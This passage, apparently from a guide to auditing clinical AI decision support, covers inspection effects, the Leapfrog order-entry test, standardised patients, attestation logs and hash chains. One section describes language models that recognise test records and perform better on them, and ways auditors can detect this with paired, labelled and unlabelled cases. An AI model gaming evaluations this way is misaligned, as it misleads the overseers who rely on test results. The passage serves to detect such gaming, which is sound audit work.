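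Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the death rate was 0.12 percentage points lower in inspection weeks (95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22). If inspections caused this difference, they led to about 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in those weeks, though the interval runs from about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was 0.38 points.

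To check whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers assigned random inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the random ones. The researchers do not know what staff did differently. There was no significant change in patient numbers, length of stay, *Clostridium difficile* infections, deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital or two measures of patient safety. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers suspect staff were more focused and attentive, but want further analysis.

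The study suggests that care improves while inspectors are in the building and slips back when they leave. An auditor who arrives unannounced should therefore read the previous day's files before she watches anyone work, and assume that the staff she sees on the wards are on their best behaviour. The study can't show that unannounced inspections work better than announced ones because, as Hinchcliff and colleagues point out, it had no announced inspections for comparison.

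### Short notice in Australia

Hinchcliff and colleagues found only four eligible studies of unannounced or short-notice hospital accreditation, two of which, the Danish trial and the Australian pilot, tested whether inspectors find more faults on such visits. They concluded that the evidence was too limited for a firm answer and suggested adding short-notice visits to announced ones, for instance to follow up on standards a hospital had failed.

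Australia replaced most announced accreditation visits with short-notice ones in July 2023. Under the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Short notice accreditation assessment* (2024), most hospitals get 24 hours' notice, remote ones get 48, and services that assessors need permission to enter, such as some prisons, get two to four weeks. A hospital can also exclude up to 20 working days in each three-year cycle if it can justify them.

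In practice, "24 hours" means one full working day. According to the Commission's *Short notice assessments*, a hospital notified on a Friday will see the assessors on Tuesday, which leaves time to change a roster. The assessors then spend at least 75% of their time in clinical areas, where surprise should help most. If they find faults, the hospital has 60 working days to fix them and knows the date of the follow-up assessment in advance, so it could improve just for that visit.

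The results so far don't show whether short notice finds more faults. The Commission's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) and *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) give the number of hospitals and day procedure services that met every requirement at the first assessment:

| Year | Short notice | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 115 of 291 (40%) | 50 of 139 (36%) |
| 2024–25 | 180 of 529 (34%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

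If surprise exposed more faults, hospitals assessed at short notice should do worse than those with announced assessments. They did slightly better in the first year and much worse in the second. But very few hospitals had announced assessments in the second year, and those that did were probably unusual, since the new rules keep announced assessments mainly for hospitals that are new to the standards. A comparison with earlier years can't isolate the effect either, because the Commission made its rating scale stricter in the same month that it introduced short notice. The Commission could have measured the effect by introducing short notice in a random half of hospitals first.

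The Commission says the new assessments reflect daily practice more accurately. That is the aim of the reform, but the Commission hasn't published a test of whether they do. Scanlan, Flenady and Judd (2024), in *Impact of short-notice accreditation assessments on hospitals' patient safety and quality culture*, found no studies of whether short notice improves safety culture. Scanlan is now following two Queensland hospitals before and after their first short-notice assessment, but two hospitals are too few to settle the question.

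### When the threat of review deters

Besides giving a more honest figure, unannounced review might make staff more careful all year. In the simplest model, this works if:

**audit probability × chance of detection × penalty > gain from skipping the check**

Suppose a doctor saves 3 minutes each time she signs without opening the image. Auditors review a random 2% of cases, notice half of the skipped checks in those cases, and send a doctor to 2 hours of retraining for each one they find. Each time she skips a check, she can expect to lose 0.02 × 0.5 × 120, or 1.2 minutes, to retraining. That is less than the 3 minutes she saves, so the audit does not deter her. If the auditors use the log and notice 90% of skipped checks, the expected loss rises to only about 2.2 minutes, so they would also have to review more than 2.8% of cases to deter her.

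Suppose the auditors do the same number of reviews, without the log, but announce that they will take all the cases from May. They will review 24% of May's cases, and a doctor who skips a check that month will lose 14.4 minutes on average. A doctor who skips one in any other month will lose nothing. Doctors will therefore check carefully only in May, and the audit figure will be misleading. If the auditors spread the reviews over the year without warning, the figure will be representative, but an average loss of 1.2 minutes per skipped check will deter nobody. A hospital that wants both a representative figure and better behaviour needs unannounced reviews, and enough of them to deter doctors from skipping checks.

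A hospital might save money by increasing the penalty instead of reviewing more cases, but auditors' mistakes would then do more harm to careful doctors. Suppose auditors wrongly fault 5% of proper checks. A careful doctor who handles 5,000 cases a year, about 100 of which are reviewed, will receive about five wrong findings and have to do 10 hours of retraining. If the penalty were ten times larger, she would have to do 100 hours.

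Hospitals rarely face a severe penalty. The Commission's *Assessment outcomes data for hospitals* covers 3,188 assessments in Australia from January 2019 to September 2026. Only 27% met the requirements at the first attempt, but every service was accredited in the end. In practice, the penalty is the work of fixing the faults, some bad publicity, and sometimes a repeat assessment.

The model also assumes that skipping is a choice, so it doesn't cover doctors who over-rely on the software without realising it.

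### Audit games

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) developed this kind of reasoning in *Audit Games*, a mathematical study motivated by organisations such as hospitals that have to catch employees who look at personal records without a good reason. In the model, the hospital first decides how often to inspect each type of case and how severe the penalty will be. The employee knows these decisions, but not which cases the hospital will inspect, and chooses the violation that benefits them most. The hospital therefore looks for the combination of inspections and penalty that leaves it best off given the employee's response.

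In the model, a harsh penalty harms the hospital even if nobody breaks the rules, for example by creating a hostile workplace, so the best penalty is not always the largest one. Blocki and colleagues provide an efficient method for calculating a nearly optimal combination, but they did not test it on real staff.

Under this model, equal inspection rates can also be wasteful. Suppose half of a doctor's images take 3 minutes to check and the other half take 1 minute. If a review detects a skipped check 90% of the time and each detection leads to 2 hours of retraining, reviewing 2% of all cases creates an expected penalty of about 2.2 minutes per skipped check. This deters her from skipping the quick checks but not the slow ones. If the auditors instead review 3% of the slow cases and 1% of the quick ones, the expected penalties are about 3.2 minutes and 1.1 minutes, which is enough to deter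 both with the same number of reviews. The auditors then have to weight the results, as with any stratified sample.

### Tip-offs, trust and secrecy

An unannounced visit loses its value if someone reveals the date, and Hinchcliff and colleagues list tip-offs as a known weakness. Staff can sometimes work out roughly when the visit will be. WH, an Australian health service, told staff in its *NSQHS Accreditation Bulletin October* (2023) that its accreditation would lapse in May 2024, so the assessment would come by the end of December, probably close to November. It added that notice would come on a Thursday for a visit starting on Monday.

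Australian accrediting agencies have to keep dates confidential, and the Danish researchers hid the assignment of hospitals even from the inspectors until a few days before the trial began. Reviewing stored cases is a simpler way to prevent leaks. If the auditor selects the cases after the care has been given, there is no date or list of patients to leak beforehand.

Another objection is that unannounced review damages trust. Hinchcliff and colleagues warn that hospitals may see it as policing rather than help, and mention concerns about corrupt or unreliable inspectors. The little evidence on staff attitudes is more encouraging. Danish inspectors reported positive reactions from managers and staff after unannounced visits, and the Australian Commission says clinicians and hospitals prefer short notice. Neither is strong evidence, because the Danish hospitals faced no consequences from the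 visits and the Australian feedback was reported by the body that introduced the reform.

Covert observation raises a harder ethical problem because the people being watched have not agreed to it. Ethics boards approved all three hand-washing studies. In Kaohsiung the covert observers signed consent forms, but the study mentions none for the staff they watched. Pan and colleagues did not record the names of staff. The Israeli hospital told staff about the cameras and did not store the footage. Using students as covert observers is also a problem because they may depend on the doctors they report on for teaching and references.

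A hospital can audit AI decision support with little secrecy. It can tell staff that auditors read stored cases and logs, what they look for and what share they review, and keep secret only which cases they select, much like the unannounced rechecks in Gujarat. People with access to the logs could still use them to watch every click, so the hospital should also say who can see them and whether it will use them to discipline individuals.

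Review after the fact comes too late to correct a doctor on the spot, even when it is done openly. Pan and colleagues recommend using open observers to teach and covert ones to measure. A hospital could likewise hold announced sessions on how to question AI advice and take its audit figures only from cases that nobody expected to be reviewed. If an auditor finds that a patient went home with a missed fracture, she should tell the hospital immediately rather than wait for the final report.

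## Test cases with known answers

A test case is an invented or prepared case with a known right answer, which the auditor enters into the system to see how it responds. If a doctor orders a drug to which the invented patient is allergic, for example, the software should warn her, and few would dispute that a missing warning is a failure. An auditor who reviews stored cases can find only the failures that happened to occur, and she often has to work out the right answer from an incomplete record.

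Test cases also let an auditor check quickly for rare dangers. She might have to read thousands of random files to find a rare failure, but she can enter a dangerous drug combination in a minute. She doesn't learn how common the danger is, though. If the software misses 5 of 50 dangerous test orders, it may miss far more or far less than 10% of the dangerous orders on the wards, because the test designer chose the mix.

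### The Leapfrog test

The best-documented example checks older software that follows fixed rules. Doctors in US hospitals order drugs through computerized physician order entry (CPOE), which compares each order with the patient's record and warns of problems such as overdoses and interactions. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, includes a test of this software in its voluntary hospital survey and publishes the results. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) set out seven steps, which the hospital's own staff carry out:

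1. They download a list of 9 to 13 invented patients, with details such as age, weight, allergies, laboratory results and diagnoses.
2. They enter these patients into the live system, or into a copy with identical ordering and warning rules.
3. They download the drug orders, which become available only after they confirm that the patients are in the system.
4. A clinician who routinely orders drugs for inpatients enters and signs each order, writes down any warning and cancels the order.
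5. They copy the results into an online form.
6. Someone designated by the chief executive affirms, with name and title, that the hospital followed the instructions in good faith and that the answers reflect the system prescribers use.
7. Leapfrog's website scores the answers immediately.

The hospital has three hours for steps 1 and 2 and another three for steps 3 to 6. If it runs over, Leapfrog records an incomplete evaluation and the hospital has to wait 120 days before trying again. The time limits make it harder to adjust the software to the orders, and the wait stops a hospital from retaking the test repeatedly to get a good score.

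Pharmacists, nurses and IT staff are not allowed to enter the orders. If a hospital shows some groups of prescribers fewer warnings than others, it has to test the version with the fewest. Without these rules, a hospital could test a configuration that most of its doctors never see.

The hospital chooses the day of the Leapfrog test, and the instructions don't require an outsider to watch the screen. A hospital could therefore switch on extra warnings for the test and switch them off afterward. Leapfrog could detect this with a second, shorter test on a day it chooses.

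### Orders that should cause no warning

Hospitals report their own results, so a hospital could claim that its software warned about every order. To detect this, Leapfrog includes control orders that should not cause a warning. If a test has 45 dangerous orders and 5 control orders, a hospital that claims 50 warnings has reported five that should not have occurred. Leapfrog then treats the test as incomplete, and the 120-day wait applies. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that Leapfrog disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals a year for reporting too many warnings on control orders or exceeding the time limit.

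The test also includes drug combinations that carry little risk, such as captopril with hydrochlorothiazide, two common blood pressure drugs. A warning about such a combination may be genuine, but it adds to the number of alerts, and doctors who see too many start to click past all of them. The feedback the hospital receives lists the low-risk combinations that its software flagged unnecessarily.

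Control orders catch only crude cheating. A pharmacist who reads the order sheet can tell which orders are dangerous, so a dishonest hospital could claim warnings for those and none for the rest. The low disqualification rate is therefore weak evidence of how many hospitals exaggerate. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) mentions that Leapfrog audits hospitals for accuracy but doesn't describe how. Screen recordings would be a stronger safeguard, because an auditor could watch a random part of each one. Leapfrog already suggests recording as a convenience for teams that work remotely.

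### Secrecy and renewal

Test content has to stay secret because vendors can exploit public test scripts, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that Leapfrog draws a slightly different test of similar difficulty for each hospital from a larger question bank. Hospitals see their score in each category, but Leapfrog identifies individual orders they got wrong only if the orders were potentially fatal or should not have caused a warning. Leapfrog Group says it limits feedback because new cases are expensive to write and full feedback would favour hospitals that had taken the test before.

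Secrecy makes the test less useful for repairs, because a hospital that scores 36% on drugs that are unsafe with a particular diagnosis has to find the gaps itself. The exception for fatal orders is a sensible compromise, since a real patient could be exposed to the same gap the next day.

The test's content also has to change as medicine does. The developers updated it twice between 2009 and 2018, mainly to keep up with the drugs hospitals use. They revised it again in 2025 and, according to Leapfrog Group's *Summary of Changes to the 2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026), in 2026, to match new clinical guidelines and drop drugs that many hospitals don't stock. Without these updates, the test could penalise hospitals for following current guidelines.

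### Results since 2008

Early results were poor. Leapfrog Group (2010) reported on 214 hospitals that took the test between June 2008 and January 2010. At the 187 hospitals that took the adult version, the software gave no appropriate warning for 52% of the orders and for 32.8% of the potentially fatal orders.

Scores have risen since. Classen and colleagues found that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores for basic checks, such as allergies, rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. Scores for advanced checks, such as whether a dose suits the patient's kidney function, rose from 29.6% but reached only 46.1%. Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75%.

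The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, so part of the change in average score could come from which hospitals took part. But Co, Holmgren and colleagues followed 1,599 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. The average score of those hospitals rose from 58.1% to 66.2%, which a change in participants can't explain.

Leapfrog's headline figure is a pass rate, not an average score. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 66% of hospitals met its standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025. Under the current standard, set out in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), doctors have to enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer. The software also has to warn about at least 60% of the common, serious errors in the test, so a hospital can pass even if its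 software misses 40% of those errors. In 2017 a score of 50% was enough for the top rating on the test, so pass rates from different years may not be comparable.

Publishing the results seems to motivate hospitals to improve. Holmgren and Bates compared hospitals just below the 50% cut-off in 2017, which received a less favourable public rating, with those just above it. The hospitals below the cut-off improved by 8.44 percentage points more the following year (95% confidence interval, 0.09 to 16.80). The gains were mainly in basic warnings, which are easier to switch on, and the researchers found no sign that nuisance alerts had increased. But because hospitals choose the test day, the test can't show whether the new warnings stayed on.

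The most useful finding for auditors of AI concerns the gap between a product and its installation. Co and colleagues tested a commercial drug database, Medi-Span, with every warning switched on, and compared it with the hospitals that used it:

| Type of danger | Product with all warnings on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Known allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
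| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route, such as injection instead of tablet | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, which has an interest in blaming low scores on its customers. But other evidence suggests that local settings matter. Co and colleagues cite a group of 16 hospitals with the same record system and drug database whose scores ranged from 26% to 89% in 2024. An auditor should therefore test the system as installed at each site rather than accept a result from the vendor or another hospital in the same group. The 94% is not a target, since doctors would probably ignore a system that displayed every possible warning.

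### Whether scores track harm

In Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?*, Leapfrog's chief executive said higher scores "hopefully" mean the systems also catch errors that could harm real patients. The main evidence is a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues, cited by Co and colleagues, of 1,000 admissions at five community hospitals. For each 5-point increase in a hospital's score, the rate of preventable drug harm was 43% lower, or about four fewer cases per 100 admissions.

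The confidence interval for that reduction runs from 12% to 63%, and the study compared scores from only five hospitals. Hospitals that set up their warnings carefully may also be careful in other ways. The estimate also gives implausible results when applied nationally. The average score rose by 11.7 points from 2009 to 2018, which would imply that preventable drug harm fell by almost three quarters, yet Classen and colleagues describe medication safety problems as still unacceptably common. The study suggests that the test measures something relevant to patients, but does not establish that each point prevents a fixed amount of harm.

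The test also can't show whether doctors respond to warnings. It gives credit for either a coloured flag at the side of the screen or an alert that interrupts the order. In 2026 Leapfrog Group's expert panel concluded that non-interruptive alerts had become less effective, and the group plans to update its expectations for 2027.

### Standardised patients

A standardised patient is an actor trained to present the same illness in the same way at every visit. If the visit is unannounced, the clinician takes the actor for a real patient. The visit tests the whole consultation, including the questions the clinician asks before any software can give advice.

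In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, standardised patients with symptoms of diabetes made 97 visits to clinics in rural China. On average, clinicians completed only 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. About 80% correctly diagnosed diabetes, but only 34% gave the correct treatment. An auditor who saw only the diagnoses would have judged the clinicians' care fairly good. Skipped questions and examinations matter for AI decision support too, because a language model that comments on a consultation has only the information the clinician enters.

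Actors posing as patients can also check whether clinical notes are accurate. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent standardised patients to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey to measure both the quality of care and the accuracy of the notes. If a doctor records that she listened to the patient's chest, the actor knows whether she did. Of 64 clinicians, 59 volunteered, so they knew about the programme in advance, and the five who declined may be the ones who most need auditing.

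The right answer should be settled before the visit. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a study of telephone triage in the Netherlands, a panel of family doctors agreed beforehand that self-care advice was reasonable for four of the seven invented problems and that callers with the other three needed to be seen the same evening.

Clinicians rarely notice the actors. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes three reports with a detection rate of about 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, the researchers recorded a rate of zero because no doctor voiced suspicion. That may be too low, since a doctor can suspect an actor without saying so.

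An auditor of imaging software needs stored images, because an actor can describe symptoms but can't fake a fracture on an X-ray. She could choose an X-ray that the software calls normal despite a confirmed fracture, enter it under an invented name and see whether the doctor finds the fracture. This directly tests for over-reliance if other doctors read the same X-ray without the AI result for comparison.

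### When the system is a language model

Co and colleagues expect AI to make drug warnings vary more between hospitals, because hospitals customise the AI and their data differ. They recommend testing it at least once a year with a test similar to Leapfrog's. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so unlike software with fixed rules, it can catch a danger in one run and miss it in the next, even with the same record and settings.

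If a model misses a danger in 20% of runs, a single test has an 80% chance of showing nothing wrong. With ten runs, the auditor has an 89% chance of seeing at least one miss. If the model misses the danger in only 5% of runs, she needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. Ten successful runs are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. She should report "caught in 8 of 10 runs" rather than "passed", since a real patient usually gets only one run.

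If an auditor can do 500 runs and wants to know how often the model fails overall, 500 different cases will usually give her a more precise estimate than 50 cases run ten times each. She can save repeated runs for testing dangers that could kill someone.

Published cases can also enter a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce a remembered answer. Even a secret case can leak if the hospital's software sends records to a developer who trains on them. The hospital's contract can forbid this, and the auditor can retire cases after use. To detect memorised answers, she can also write cases in pairs. For example, two invented patients are prescribed nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that is unsafe in severe kidney failure. They are identical except that one has severe kidney failure and the other has healthy kidneys. A model that has memorised the warning will probably give it for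 both. The order for the healthy patient also serves as a control, since it should not trigger that warning.

An auditor can check whether test cases leaked into a model's training data by comparing its accuracy on old and new cases. If the model gets 90% of the old cases right but only 70% of equally difficult new ones, it was probably trained on the old ones.

Invented records may also look artificial, and language models can often distinguish tests from real use. A record called "Test Patient 4", with no earlier visits and a dozen drug orders signed and cancelled within an hour, is easy to recognise as a test. The auditor can start from a real record, change the identifying details, keep the untidy notes and spread the orders over several days. To check the result, she can mix ten invented records with ten real ones and ask a clinician who hasn't seen them to pick out the invented ones.

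An auditor can also use test cases to measure gaming by running the same 200 cases twice, once labelled as a test and once unlabelled. If the model catches 95% of the dangers with the label and 80% without it, its performance depends on whether it detects a test. Similar results in both runs are weaker evidence against gaming, because the model may have detected that the unlabelled cases were tests too.

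### Invented patients in live records

Realistic test cases are also more dangerous, because hospital staff may act on them. A pharmacy could prepare a tenfold overdose for a fictional patient, and a porter could deliver it to the real patient in the bed listed on the order. A sepsis alert could send a nurse to an empty room while someone else needs her.

Leapfrog Group tells hospitals to notify the relevant departments if they run the test in the live system, so that nobody fills the orders or bills the invented patients. The prescriber also has to cancel each order before entering the next one for the same patient. These precautions work for an announced test of a few hours, but they would reveal an unannounced one.

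The hospital can give invented patients' records a hidden marker that the pharmacy, laboratory and billing systems can read but the AI and the audited clinicians can't. Someone outside the audited department keeps a list of these patients and can stop the test at any time. That person also has to intercept urgent calls, since a radiologist who finds a fracture in a test case will try to reach the patient. Afterwards the hospital closes the records and excludes them from its statistics, including its monitoring figures.

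A separate copy of the system avoids most of these risks, so it is the better choice for testing the software alone. The auditor should first run a few cases in both versions, because a copy that missed the last update can give different warnings. But a copy can't show how doctors behave on a busy night, so a test of over-reliance still needs cases in the live system or actors in the clinic.

Actors who pose as patients, known as standardised patients, also need protection. In *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, researchers in Pakistan taught 23 of them how to avoid taking medicines or having injections or invasive tests. The actors' visits also take up appointments that real patients could have used, so an auditor should make few visits and avoid full emergency departments.

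## Timestamped attestation and what it proves

For most patients, the main evidence that a doctor checked the AI's advice is her signature. An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that she did a particular thing. It records who signed, what she claims to have done, when she did it, and what she had seen.

In the hip fracture case, the standard line in the note covers only the first two. It doesn't give the time of the review, which may be hours before the signature, or list the images she opened. An auditor could check a fuller statement, such as "At 02:12 I opened both X-ray views and the AI result 'no fracture', and I saw no fracture myself."

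Each part of the attestation can be false while the others are true. A colleague may have used a computer where the doctor was still logged in. The doctor may have opened the image without studying it, or signed at the end of the shift for reviews she only half remembers. She may also have seen an AI result that the software later replaced.

### How often signed records are untrue

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency doctors' notes with what the doctors did. Observers followed nine doctors in specialist training through 180 consultations at two teaching hospitals. They ticked off each physical examination on a checklist and audio-recorded the conversations. The doctors had agreed to this but believed the researchers were studying how they used their time.

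According to the notes, doctors had asked about symptoms in a median of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recordings supported a median of 5. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Much of the gap came from a stock sentence, present in over half of the notes, that all other systems were negative. Without it, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. The observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examination entries that they could have verified by watching.

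An unconfirmed entry may still be true, because a supervising doctor also signed each note and may have examined the patient when no observer was there. But the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the doctors' favour, and three of the original twelve doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. If those three kept the least accurate notes, the true gap is larger.

The error rate varied by body region. When patients came with abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region lacked confirmation, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat. Doctors mostly did the examinations that mattered for the patient and let the software's ready-made text fill in the rest. They had a reason to leave that text in, because US payment rules had long rewarded longer notes. A doctor who regards the AI result as a formality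 may regard the line about reviewing it as one too, so a hospital should never fill in that line for her.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, found a similar gap in an operating theatre in Copenhagen. The surgical safety checklist lists items, such as the patient's identity and allergies, that the team should go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves. A nurse ticks off the 28 items on a computer. The researchers compared these ticks with video of 45 gynaecological operations. On average, the record showed 89% of the items as done, but on the video the team completed only 47%.

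The video figure may understate safety, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked the allergies got no credit. But the staff knew about the cameras and had consented to them, so they may have been more careful than usual. The gap between the record and the video is harder to explain for the last stage of the checklist, which was recorded as done in 93% of operations, or about 42, but took place in 36 on video.

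The ticks also looked too regular. In 31 of the operations, the record for the first stage was nearly complete, and 12 of its 15 items had a tick every time. Real behaviour usually varies more. The record contained no times for the items, so the researchers couldn't use it to check whether the team had done them at the right moment.

Paying people to attest doesn't guarantee that their statements are accurate either. To receive the US government's incentive payments for electronic health records, doctors had to attest to "meaningful use" of the software, for example that they had assessed its security risks. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, reported its audit of these statements in *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017). The auditors drew a simple random sample of 100 from the 250,470 doctors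 and other professionals who received payments between May 2011 and June 2014, and asked them for the supporting documents.

Fourteen had received payments they weren't entitled to. One had used 90 days of data instead of a full year, and one saw fewer than 20% of patients at a site with certified software, when the rules required at least half. The other twelve couldn't support what they had attested. Six of them, for example, couldn't produce a security risk assessment.

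Improper payments averaged $2,912 per professional in the sample of 100. Multiplying that by 250,470 gives the watchdog's estimate of $729 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $402 million to $1,056 million. The twelve unsupported statements may still have been true, since a doctor could have done the assessment and lost the paperwork. But the rules required doctors to keep it for six years, and an auditor can't credit an assessment without it.

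The agency that made the payments replied that it already aimed its audits at the riskiest cases. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that those audits weren't catching errors of this kind and recommended checking a random sample.

These studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be averaged into a rate of false signatures, and none of them concerned AI advice. But they show why an auditor should ask how often staff sign for acts they haven't done. Suppose doctors actually review 60% of AI results. They sign for all of these, and also for 95% of the results they didn't review, because the line is part of the template. Out of 1,000 results, they sign for 600 that they reviewed and 380 that they didn't. A signed result therefore has a 61% chance (600 in 980) of having been reviewed, barely above the 60% for any result. The 20 unsigned results are more informative,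 since none of them were reviewed.

### What the log should record

Software can make a signature testable by recording the events around it, such as the opening of an image. In the same example, if doctors open the image without studying it for a fifth of the results they don't review, they sign the result and open the image for 600 reviewed results and 76 unreviewed ones. When a doctor has done both, there is therefore an 89% chance that the result was properly reviewed.

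To test all four parts of an attestation, an auditor needs at least seven kinds of entry, each with a time:

| Event | What to record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | Name and version of the software, and its settings | Whether an update explains a change in errors |
| Input arrives | The image, data or prompt that the software received | Whether the software had the facts it needed |
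| Output appears | The exact words or marks on the screen, and who was logged in | Whether the doctor could have seen the advice before deciding |
| Doctor opens the record | Which images or pages, with opening and closing times | Whether she looked at the evidence |
| Doctor gives a first opinion | The opinion, before the AI output appears | Whether she reached the same view without the AI |
| Doctor changes something | Old and new versions, and who made the change | Whether the advice changed her mind, and whether anyone edited the note later |
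| Doctor signs | The account and the exact statement | Whether the earlier entries support the statement |

The software should log when the output appeared on a screen, not only when the model produced it. In the hip fracture case, the software could have finished at 02:09 while the doctor saw the result at 02:16, after she had decided to send the patient home. An auditor who had only the first time could wrongly conclude that she had the advice when she decided.

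HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, has drafted a common format for part of this, called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. It lets a hospital record the model and its version, the data and prompt the model received, the AI system as author of the output and a human as its verifier. A much simpler option is to tag data as influenced by AI, but HL7 points out that the existing tag doesn't indicate whether a clinician reviewed the output.

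Naming a human verifier is better than using a tag, but it is also an attestation, and the hospital still needs the viewing times from its own software to test it. HL7 also suggests that the most detailed record may not be justified after the first period of use, because it is so long. Dropping that detail would weaken an audit, since drift and software updates come later. A hospital can instead shorten the record by storing the model's description once per version and having each case refer to it.

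### Clocks, append-only logs and hash chains

Times from different systems can mislead an auditor if the clocks disagree. Suppose the health record shows that a doctor signed at 02:14:00, and the image viewer shows that she opened the X-ray at 02:15:30. She seems to have signed before looking at the X-ray. But if the viewer's clock is three minutes fast, she opened the X-ray at 02:12:30, a minute and a half before she signed.

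The hospital can let a central server add the time to each event instead of relying on the doctor's computer, whose clock may be wrong or easy to change. All servers should regularly set their clocks from the same source and log any correction. If a computer loses its connection, its events reach the server late, so the log should keep both the computer's time and the server's. The log should also use a time standard without daylight saving. Otherwise 01:30 occurs twice on the night the clocks go back, and an auditor can't tell which of two events came first.

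Software can add entries to an append-only log, but nobody can edit or delete them, so a correction becomes a new entry. If the doctor in the hip fracture case learns six days later that the patient has returned and then adds "hip X-ray reviewed, no fracture seen" to her note, the log will keep both the original note and the addition, each with its time. The addition may be true, but the auditor will know that the doctor wrote it after she learned the outcome.

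Someone always has the technical power to change stored data, however, even if ordinary users don't. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses hashes, the short codes described earlier that change if anyone alters the data:

1. The software writes the first entry, such as "02:12:30, X-ray opened", and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, adds the first hash to it, and calculates a hash of the two together.
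3. It continues in this way, so that every hash depends on all the entries before it.
4. Once an hour, the hospital sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as the auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recalculates the whole chain and compares it with the hashes she received.

If an administrator changes 02:12:30 to 02:10:30, the first hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. He could recalculate the whole chain to make it consistent, but it would then differ from the hashes the auditor already has. If the auditor receives a hash every hour, the administrator can rewrite only the most recent hour undetected. The hashes take up almost no space, and the auditor can't read patient data from them.

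A hash chain protects only what the software wrote. If the log is faulty from the start, as the government alleged of eClinicalWorks, the chain will preserve the faulty entries. It also can't reveal events that the software never logged, such as a doctor viewing images through a phone app that keeps no record.

An auditor can look for both problems by using the system herself. She opens a prepared case, skips an image, changes an opinion and signs, noting the time of each action, and then compares her notes with the log. If 50 actions all appear correctly, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% for the share of actions that the log misses or gets wrong. She should include awkward actions, such as closing a window without signing, because errors are more likely there.

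### Forty signatures in six minutes

Suppose a log shows that a doctor signed 40 AI recommendations between 17:50 and 17:56, each about 250 words long. With each signature, she stated that she had read the recommendation in full. She signed one every nine seconds on average.

Most adults read roughly 250 words a minute, so 40 recommendations would take her about 40 minutes. She would have to read almost 1,700 words a minute to finish one in nine seconds. An auditor could allow for fast readers by setting the limit at 600 words a minute, or 25 seconds per recommendation, and nine seconds would still be far too short.

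The auditor has to check when the doctor opened the recommendations before concluding that the statements are false. If the doctor read each one while seeing the patient and signed them all at the end of the shift, the six minutes show only that she signed quickly. If she first opened them at 17:50, she can't have read them all in full.

The average also doesn't show how she divided her time. She may have signed 39 recommendations in three seconds each and spent four minutes on the last, in which case she may have read only the last one properly. The auditor should therefore look at each interval separately.

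The same nine seconds would mean something else for a short result. A doctor can read "no fracture" in one second, which leaves eight to examine the X-ray. An experienced radiologist might recognise a clearly normal hip that fast, so the log doesn't establish whether the doctor examined the image. Timestamps can rarely prove such a claim, although they can disprove one when too little time has passed.

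### The dispute over Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about signing speed concerns insurance claims, not advice to clinicians. Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses software called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to compare the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays if they match, and otherwise one of its doctors signs off on the denial.

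In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

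Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. It says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document with statements from both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

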